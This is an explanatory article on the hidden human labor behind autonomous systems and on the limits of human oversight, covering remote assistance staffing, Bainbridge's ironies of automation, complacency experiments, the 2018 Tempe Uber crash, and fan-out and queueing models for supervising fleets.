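# Human labor inside autonomous AI systems and what it means for oversight

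## What counts as human labor in an autonomous system

An autonomous system performs a task for some period without a person making each decision. Examples include robotaxis, patrol drones, software that removes banned posts and AI agents that write code. A system can be autonomous in this sense however many people label its training data, help it when it gets stuck, check its output or repair it. Much of the research on this labor is about pay and recognition, but the labor also affects safety, because a mistake does less damage when somebody can notice and stop it.

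A robotaxi can have no driver, on board or remote, and still depend on hundreds of people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Because people work in shifts, filling 70 positions day and night takes more than 300 employees, not counting those who clean and repair the cars. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that it does not use remote driving to perform driving tasks, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Its agents provide remote assistance, which means they advise a vehicle that controls its own steering and braking. In teleoperation, by contrast, a person directly controls a machine from a distance.

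### Kinds of labor

People work on a system before anyone uses it, while it runs, and after it has acted. At each stage they may perform the task themselves, help the system perform it, check the result, or maintain the equipment and code.

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performs the task** | Staff do the job by hand so that programmers can learn its patterns | A caller finishes a booking that the software could not complete | A clerk redoes a case that the system got wrong |
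| **Helps the system** | An annotator labels pictures | A remote assistant answers a question from a stopped car | A transcriber corrects misheard speech, which becomes new training data |
| **Checks it** | A tester compares outputs with known answers | An operator approves each message before it goes out | A reviewer hears an appeal and can reverse the decision |
| **Maintains it** | An engineer installs and calibrates sensors | A technician frees a stuck robot | A mechanic repairs damage, and a programmer fixes the fault |

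*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) covers much of this variety. It uses 908 questionnaires and a set of interviews to study French micro-workers, people who do very small online tasks for piece rates. It distinguishes AI preparation (producing and labeling data), AI verification (checking outputs) and AI impersonation (doing the work in place of the software). One case is the start-up Julie Desk, which sold an email assistant that schedules meetings. Its founders first answered every request by hand for eight months, looking for patterns that data scientists could turn into code. Later the software prepared the replies and operators approved them. The types overlap in practice, since an operator who corrects a reply on the spot is both checking the software and doing its job. Tubaro and colleagues expect demand for this work to last, because each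 new use of AI brings new data to label and new outputs to check.

Only part of this labor is oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. The person may intervene while the system runs, or later by reversing a faulty decision or adjusting the system's parameters. Monitoring performance and making engineering decisions fall outside the definition, even when the same employee also oversees the system. By this definition, a moderator who can restore a wrongly deleted post is doing oversight, but an annotator who draws boxes around pedestrians to train a car is not. Remote assistants are harder to classify. Answering a car's request for help with a blocked lane is oversight only if the assistant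 can also see that the car is about to do something wrong and prevent it.

### Hidden labor

One of the two dominant terms in research on labor that customers do not see is "ghost work." *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) uses it for the human work, often deliberately hidden, that powers apps, websites and AI systems. Typically, a program sends out a task through an online platform, a person completes it for a small payment, and the customer assumes that software produced the result.

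Heteromation is the older and broader term. Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014) contrasts it with automation, which aimed to keep people out of nearly every point of a process. Heteromated systems push critical tasks back onto people, often the end users. Their later book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, defines the term as the extraction of economic value from cheap or free labor in computer networks. Customers who scan their own groceries are one example. Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović's *On the Margins of the Machine* (2015) describes another, the owners of robot vacuum cleaners. The makers sell the Roomba as autonomous, but its owners clear the floor, put up barriers and free it when it gets stuck. Nemer and Sobral's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025) applies the idea to current AI, with examples ranging from training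 self-driving cars to moderating misinformation.

Both terms serve an argument about exploitation, and neither describes the same set of people as oversight does. A company may pay its safety monitors well and name them in its brochures without giving them any means of stopping anything, while an anonymous pieceworker may decide the outcome. The terms help identify people whom a count of labor is likely to miss, especially contractors and customers.

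### Four ways to count

Estimates of how many people a system needs usually use one of four measures, which can give very different numbers for the same system. For example, one count of staff at the robotaxi company Cruise was once more than one worker per car, while another was a single assistant for many cars, and both could be true.

The **on-duty ratio** is the number of systems in service divided by the number of people working on them at a given moment. Waymo's figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents give about 43 vehicles per agent. This measure comes closest to showing how thinly a company spreads attention, but it depends on how many vehicles are actually in service. If half the fleet were parked or charging, the ratio would be about 21. It also leaves out workers on other shifts and everyone whose job is not remote assistance. It doesn't show whether 43 vehicles per agent is safe,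 which depends on fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise before performance falls.

**People on the payroll.** A week has 168 hours. An employee with a 40-hour contract who is away for six weeks of the year, on vacation, sick or in training, works 46 weeks out of 52, which averages about 35 hours a week. One seat that must never be empty therefore needs

168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 employees.

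This is the staffing multiplier, roughly five. For a seat with other opening hours, the number of employees is the hours per week that the seat must be filled, divided by the productive hours of one employee. For a seat filled around the clock, the multiplier would be 4.2 if each employee had a full 40 productive hours a week, and 5.6 if long breaks and handovers reduced that to 30. Waymo's 70 seats would then require between 294 and 392 people, with 336 as the central figure. Payroll is the right measure for cost and employment. It exaggerates oversight because it counts cleaners along with supervisors, and it can understate labor because it omits the contractor's staff and the customer who rescues the vacuum cleaner.

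**Interventions per unit of work.** The intervention rate is how often people step in, per hour, mile, order or decision. Gray and Suri give the example of Uber, which asks drivers for a selfie and, when software finds that it doesn't match the photo on file, sends both pictures to an online worker. Such checks decide about one in 100 of Uber's US pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day. If each took half a minute, they would occupy about 22 full-time employees.

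The reported rate of human help also depends on the unit and on what counts as help. Waymo's vehicles drive over four million miles a week, or about ten miles per ride. If they requested help 40,000 times in a week (an invented number), the company could truthfully report about one request per ten rides or one per hundred miles. At Julie Desk, operators checked all of the software's replies before sending them and corrected 20 percent, so the rate of human intervention was 20 percent counting only corrections and 100 percent counting every check.

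Multiplying the number of interventions per hour by their average length in hours gives the share of a system's running time in which a person is dealing with it. If 1,000 cars each need help 2 percent of the time, 20 people are busy on average. This average doesn't show surges in demand. A power cut or a street festival can leave a hundred cars needing help at once, and some of them will have to wait. The share also depends on whether the company counts time spent watching. If a monitor watches a screen for eight hours without intervening, a company that logs only actions records none of that time, while one that logs attention records all of it.

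### Real control

None of these measures shows whether the people could prevent harm. Real control is the ability to notice a problem, understand it in time, and change what the system does. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions that an overseer must meet, and these cover most of what a test of real control needs.

A person has causal power when they can make a relevant difference, for example by pressing a working stop button. A broken button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a procedure in which nobody acts on the overseer's objections. People seem to notice when they lack this power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

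Epistemic access means knowing enough for the purpose about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would bring about. Self-control is the capacity to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues mention the overseer of an autonomous fleet whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a version of this problem in 1983, about people who monitor machines that seldom fail. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed may meet the other conditions and still approve cases without proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects this condition to job design, on the grounds that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

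Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree, and they list time pressure among the things that erode them. A person with a few seconds to react to a warning cannot learn enough, and a person with a split second to override the system cannot do so. There is a good case for making time per decision a fifth condition, because it is the one that changes when a company adds systems faster than staff. It is also easy to calculate by dividing the reviewers' total working time by the number of cases. Ten reviewers who receive 600 cases an hour have one minute for each. If the number of cases doubles, they have 30 seconds, with the same stop button and the same training. If a proper examination takes five minutes, those ten people can oversee only 120 cases an hour, however many they approve. Real workloads can be similar. The essay *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports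 that employers expect some content moderators to finish one task every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour.

The Uber check shows that a worker can meet some of the conditions but not others. Gray and Suri imagine the worker as Ayesha, who sits at a kitchen table in Hyderabad and compares two thumbnail photos while a timer runs down. Her click decides whether the driver may pick up his passenger, so she has causal power. But she does not know that he shaved off his beard the night before, and if the timer runs out before she answers, she earns nothing. She is not an Uber employee, so a payroll count would omit her. The intervention rate would include her click but would not show how little she knew or how fast she had to decide.

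### Support staff and the claim of autonomy

A defender of the word "autonomous" can reply that every machine has support staff. An elevator carries passengers without an attendant, but mechanics service it, inspectors certify it and somebody answers its emergency telephone. Nobody considers the elevator manual as a result. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company that employs remote assistants can truthfully call its cars autonomous.

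The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) gives this reply some authority. The Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". It added that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". If so, the presence of supervisors cannot refute a claim of autonomy. The Board had its own motive for saying this, because it believed that images of uncontrolled machines were holding back a technology the military ought to use more. But it also reported that the armed forces had rushed unmanned systems into combat and then needed more staff to work around what the systems could not do.

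The reply holds against someone who only points out that people are involved, but it is much weaker when people do the task itself. If Julie Desk's operators had gone home, no customer would have received an answer, whereas an elevator runs for weeks after the mechanic leaves. A robotaxi is somewhere in between, since without its assistants it would presumably keep driving until it met a scene it could not resolve. How long a system works unattended and whether its staff must grow in proportion to its output are better guides to its autonomy than whether it has staff.

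The reply also does not protect a seller who tells customers that no humans are involved. Gray told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review that the same labor arguably becomes ghost work when the product is sold on the claim that no humans take part. Robotaxi companies acknowledge their remote staff, but outsiders have had difficulty learning much more. Seven companies answered Markey's questions, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) still found "a stunning lack of transparency" about what these workers do.

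## What happens to people who monitor automation

Putting a person in charge of a machine does not keep that person alert or practiced. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Her central example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

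### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove them. Human error stays, because designers make mistakes too. The operator also stays, to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to helping anyone perform them. They usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

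Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal running, because it happens when something is already wrong.

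Barry Strauch's 2017 paper, also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes a cruise ship on which this happened. Strauch had worked on the case at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The captain and his deputy had switched on the automatic navigation system with the wrong sea state setting. When the ship wandered and alarms sounded, they raised the limit on its steering, and later left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about these settings, saw the turns growing, switched to manual steering and made them worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

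To diagnose a fault, an operator needs to know how the process behaves. People learn this by acting on the process and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually run plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time for this and acts on very little information.

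Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

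Bainbridge saw a more serious irony of monitoring in that the company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule the machine.

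Bainbridge called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that makes decisions people can't make well themselves. That is too strong for some work, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A dispatcher who could never compute the best route through 200 addresses can still see that a proposed route sends a truck over a closed bridge. Her conclusion fits better when the person checking can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

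The job is also unpleasant because it is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night crew ran the process by hand unless a manager was there.

### Experiments on missed failures

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software watched for system malfunctions. The software caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant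 software were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people working with the varying software.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Its 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, had four gauges on their screens. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If it did not, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The software corrected 14 of the 16 faults for half of the constant group and 9 for the other half. For the variable group, it switched between these two levels.

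The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80 percent of the software's failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not catch up, although both groups had been about equally good at the task when they did it by hand.

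The experimenters had told participants that the software was imperfect and that they must catch what it missed. To explain why so many failed to, Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. This fits the surprising result that software that missed seven of sixteen malfunctions made people about as complacent as software that missed two of sixteen. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task manually.

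Competing tasks seem to have caused much of the problem. The participants had been told to concentrate on tracking and fuel, and in the 1993 paper the effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. This seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can monitor for long, but the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were frequent. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, or 96 an hour, and the better software left 12 of those to the participant. At the same malfunction rate, software that caught 99.9 percent would leave about one every ten hours, which is longer than a normal shift.

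Real systems can fail even more rarely. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) discusses systems that fail about once in ten million hours of use, and whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. However, too much trust may not fully explain lapses. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) reports an experiment with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found that the two were independent. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

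Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and beginners become complacent when monitoring automation, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome this. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. This bias affects teams as well as individuals.

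Monitoring automation impairs people's ability to respond to a problem as well as to notice it. Strauch cites a driving-simulator study by Larsson and colleagues in which another car unexpectedly cut in. Drivers of highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake than people driving manually, whether or not they had used the automation before. In a similar study by Strand and colleagues, drivers responded more slowly to a braking car the more automation they had.

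### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data and cameras.

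Uber's Tempe center had 254 operators and 16 supervisors for 40 cars, or more than six operators per car, but each car carried only one operator at a time. Until the fall of 2017, one operator had watched the road, ready to take control, while another sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars.

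Vasquez began her training in the recording job and switched to working alone in October 2017. According to the NTSB, the change left the remaining operator with more to do, and the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of her duties.

Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her last trip, the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent nearly 11 of them (34 percent) looking down toward the bottom of the center console. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car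 hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost the history of her movement with each change. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency and to rely on the operator. No alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact.

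At full braking the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. Even a driver who reacted instantly when the software registered the emergency could not have stopped in time, so Vasquez had to see the danger earlier to prevent the crash by stopping. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez's brake worked, and she had enough time to use it if she was watching the road.

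Uber could have found out that Vasquez, its test operator, often was not watching the road. A camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager.

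The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the actions of Herzberg, who had taken drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk. The NTSB described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so streaming a television show at work may reflect complacency as well as misconduct. After 18 earlier cases, Uber had reason to expect more.

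Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fox News reported her lawyers' claim that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show *The Voice* was playing. If they were right, some of the distraction came from her job. Records showed that her account was streaming a show throughout the trip, but that alone does not establish where she was looking.

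### Safer systems with the same problems

Strauch's subtitle describes Bainbridge's ironies as "still unresolved after all these years." He argues that no developer can guarantee a system will always behave as expected, so regulators and the public will keep demanding that people be available to intervene. Those people will face the difficulties that Bainbridge described.

His most persuasive evidence is an error that airline pilots made in three accidents over about 30 years. Each time, they relied on an automatic throttle to control the aircraft's speed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. In New York in 1984, the throttle malfunctioned, and the plane landed 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. Near Amsterdam in 2009, another malfunction let the speed fall from the selected 144 knots to 107, and nine people died. In San Francisco in 2013, the throttle worked as designed,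 but it had stopped controlling speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand, and only a small visual cue showed this. The mistake recurred even though investigators study aviation accidents thoroughly and circulate their findings worldwide.

Strauch also acknowledges that accidents have become less frequent. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge's paper appeared. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the one in San Francisco. He attributes the improvement to more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and to systems that warn pilots of terrain, storms and other aircraft.

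A system can become safer while its monitor becomes worse. If software misses a share *m* of hazards, and the person misses a share *h* of those, the share that gets past both is

*m* × *h*.

In an invented example, an improvement cuts the software's misses from 10 percent of hazards to 1 percent. The person monitoring it grows complacent and now misses 80 percent of what the software misses, up from 20 percent. The share of hazards that both miss still falls, from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. This holds only if the software has really improved. Uber's software was still under development and had known gaps, so a complacent monitor was much more dangerous there than in a mature system.

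Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, question the idea that people are the weak part of a system. They argue that engineers who study human performance still compare people with machines and try to eliminate variation in how people work, even though systems function because people use that variation to make up for what designers failed to foresee. In one of their examples, heart surgery teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before each procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. In another, Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not prepare for the effects of a piece of software because nobody had told them it existed.

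This is a good argument for giving operators more knowledge and more freedom to act. It is less useful for monitoring, because the surgical teams were busy with the patient and the equipment, while Vasquez had almost nothing to do. Hollnagel and Dekker rely on cases and do not count how often human variation prevents harm or causes it. Such a count would be difficult, because accident reports describe failed interventions much more often than successful ones.

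### Design changes with measured benefits

The best-supported change in the Tempe case is to have the car brake in an emergency without relying on the operator. Uber's modified Volvo came with an automatic emergency brake, but Uber disabled it during autonomous driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With no action by the driver, the brake avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation it came on only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear.

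The simulation came from the manufacturer, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British organization, tested the same car model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's brake switched on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. Bainbridge had recommended the same approach. She wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

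Another approach is to have people regularly do the work themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment, also with 24 people, who alternated ten-minute blocks of manual control with blocks in which software took over one of their three tasks. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. When they returned to manual control, their performance showed no lasting decline. While a task was automated, they noticed at most half of the small deviations the experimenters had built into it. Bainbridge had proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The airline in the San Francisco crash, by contrast, required as much automation as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

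Bainbridge's warning against artificially raising the failure rate is a reason not to make software fail more erratically, even if the variable-reliability experiment seems to support doing so. She argued that operators would stop trusting the system. They may then do the work twice. She cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

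Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously." Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and switched itself off, and the plane went into a spiraling dive. The pilots recovered control seconds before the plane would have hit the sea. Tan and colleagues discuss automation that becomes less reliable without any signal, so operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors.

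Alarms help only if people interpret them correctly. After an oil pipeline broke in Michigan in 2010, controllers misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the break.

There is less evidence for closer supervision of operators. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB considered the second operator and the camera a first step, but did not measure their effect on attention. Some cars check attention by sensing the driver's grip on the steering wheel, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) points out that drivers can defeat such a sensor by placing an object on the wheel.

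## How many systems one person can supervise

Vasquez had one car to watch. Remote supervision saves labor only if one person covers several systems, and researchers who study robots have tried to calculate how many. They start from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system runs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to deal with it once it needs help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two in an estimate of fan-out:

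FO = NT ÷ IT + 1.

A hypothetical delivery robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The ratio counts the other robots a person can help while the first one runs, and the added one is the first robot.

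Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. Its neglect time ends when its effectiveness drops below a chosen minimum, so a company that accepts a lower minimum gets a higher fan-out from the same robot. Cluttered surroundings shorten neglect time. Slowing the robot down lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

Interaction time consists mostly of thinking. The person has to choose which robot to help, work out what situation it is in, plan a solution and turn the plan into a command. Choosing and working out the situation take longer as the number of robots grows, so a measurement with one robot underestimates the interaction time with ten. If the delivery robot's one minute became a minute and a half in a larger team, fan-out would fall from 10 to 7. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of understanding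 each new situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

The formula also assumes identical robots that work independently. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to help all the others. If nine robots need a minute of help each, one person cannot also supervise a tenth that needs attention every five minutes, even if the nine could run unattended for an hour.

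### Tests with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had groups of eight people race for cash prizes. Each person used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets hidden in a maze. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at a given moment. It was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and kept going, and 5.11 for robots that planned a path around whatever was nearby. For the planning robots, fan-out was 9.09 with fewer obstacles, but only 3.97 with a smaller display that forced people to scroll. When the simplest robots moved at triple speed, fan-out dropped from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

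Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing robots at random and timing how long they ran without help. The results were consistently too high because people redirected robots before they got stuck and gave them short, easy goals, not trusting them with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the time a robot kept working after a command. A company that estimates fan-out from unattended test runs could overestimate it for the same reason. Even the corrected figures may be too high, since the simulated robots never crashed and gave people less reason to distrust them than real ones would.

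Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements on individual robots could predict a team's performance. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, then asked 24 others to run teams of three simulated robots. The predicted completion times were mostly close to the actual ones, but in the most complex worlds, teams with simple robots finished much faster than predicted. Their operators had reduced their workload by parking robots in different regions and ignoring any robot that had no goal nearby. This strategy made sense for collecting goals, but it would be a poor way to supervise machines that can hurt someone while unattended.

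### Adding waiting time

The original formula assumes that help starts the moment a system needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

Waiting time includes time when the operator is busy with another vehicle and time when the operator has not noticed a problem. If the hypothetical delivery robot waits an average of two minutes before its one minute of help, fan-out falls from 10 to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4.

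Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The aircraft flew most of the mission themselves. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem, and problems waited in the queue for an average of 35 seconds. When an operator failed to notice a problem, the average wait was 263.7 seconds. The experimenters recorded such a wait only if the operator was not working on anything else, so a log of busy time would have shown spare capacity. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

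Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software did. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Software that recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods caused the largest problems, because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed them. Only three people used each version of the software, so the ranking is uncertain, but the result suggests that advice meant to save operators' attention can distract them.

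The corrected formula is still a rough upper limit, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. It counts a vehicle's time in the queue as operator time, even though the operator is helping another vehicle while it waits. The waits also came from teams of four aircraft and would be longer with eight, so they can't be used in the formula to find the limit for a larger team. Predicting how waits grow requires a model of the queue.

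### A queue with a fixed fleet

Take an invented fleet of 800 vehicles in which each vehicle asks for help about every two hours and each request takes one minute. The fleet makes 400 requests an hour, which is 400 minutes of work, so on average about seven agents are busy. Call centers estimate waiting with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied to remote operators. If *a* is the average number of busy agents and *m* the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

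*X* ÷ (*S* + *X*),

where *X* is (*a*^*m* ÷ *m*!) × *m* ÷ (*m* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*i* ÷ *i*! for every *i* from 0 to *m* − 1. With *a* = 6.67 and *m* = 10, about 17 percent of requests wait, and those wait 18 seconds on average. Ten agents are enough.

Now suppose road conditions change and each vehicle needs help after only 10 minutes of driving. Ten agents can still answer only 600 requests an hour. Erlang C no longer gives an answer, because it treats requests as arriving at the same rate however long the queue is, and such a queue would grow forever. In a fixed fleet, a vehicle that is already waiting does not ask again. Textbooks use a separate model for this case. O'Reilly's *12.6 Finite Population Model (M / M / 1 with Finite Source)* applies it to maintenance for ten commuter airplanes.

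With 800 vehicles and 600 answers an hour, each vehicle gets help once every 80 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and receives help for one, so its wait is

(800 × 1 ÷ 10) − 10 − 1 = 69 minutes.

At any moment about 100 vehicles are driving, 10 are receiving help and 690 are waiting for it. To avoid the queue, the company would need more than 70 agents.

The on-duty ratio is 80 vehicles per agent before and during the surge. The original fan-out formula gives 121 vehicles per agent in normal conditions and 11 in the surge, so the same staffing is adequate normally but far too low during the surge. Averages over a longer period hide the difference. If the surge lasted one hour, the average number of busy agents over the whole day would still be about seven. The company's records would show agents answering 50 percent more requests than usual in the worst hour, which could look like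 good performance if nobody also recorded how long the vehicles waited.

### Shared staff and simultaneous requests

When vehicles ask for help independently, one large shared group of agents is more efficient than many small ones, because a busy moment in one part of the fleet usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere. A common rule sets the number of agents at the average workload plus a reserve proportional to the square root of that workload. In the invented fleet, the reserve is 10 − 6.67 = 3.33 agents. A fleet 100 times as large keeps 667 agents busy on average, 100 times as many, but its reserve is only ten times as large, at 33. It therefore needs 700 agents instead of 1,000.

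Goodall's estimate for the entire United States depends on this effect. It assumes that all driving is automated, that each vehicle asks for help once in 397 hours, and that each request takes five minutes. 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could then handle all the requests. Tightening the permitted hourly failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raised the number of operators by only 6.3 percent.

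These savings come from keeping people busier. The ten agents in the small fleet are busy 67 percent of the time, but the 700 are busy 95 percent of the time, and Goodall's figures imply about the same for the busiest hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Erlang C doesn't account for this decline, because it assumes an agent's hundredth answer is as quick and as good as the first. Goodall notes a reviewer's point that the work might require shorter shifts and more breaks.

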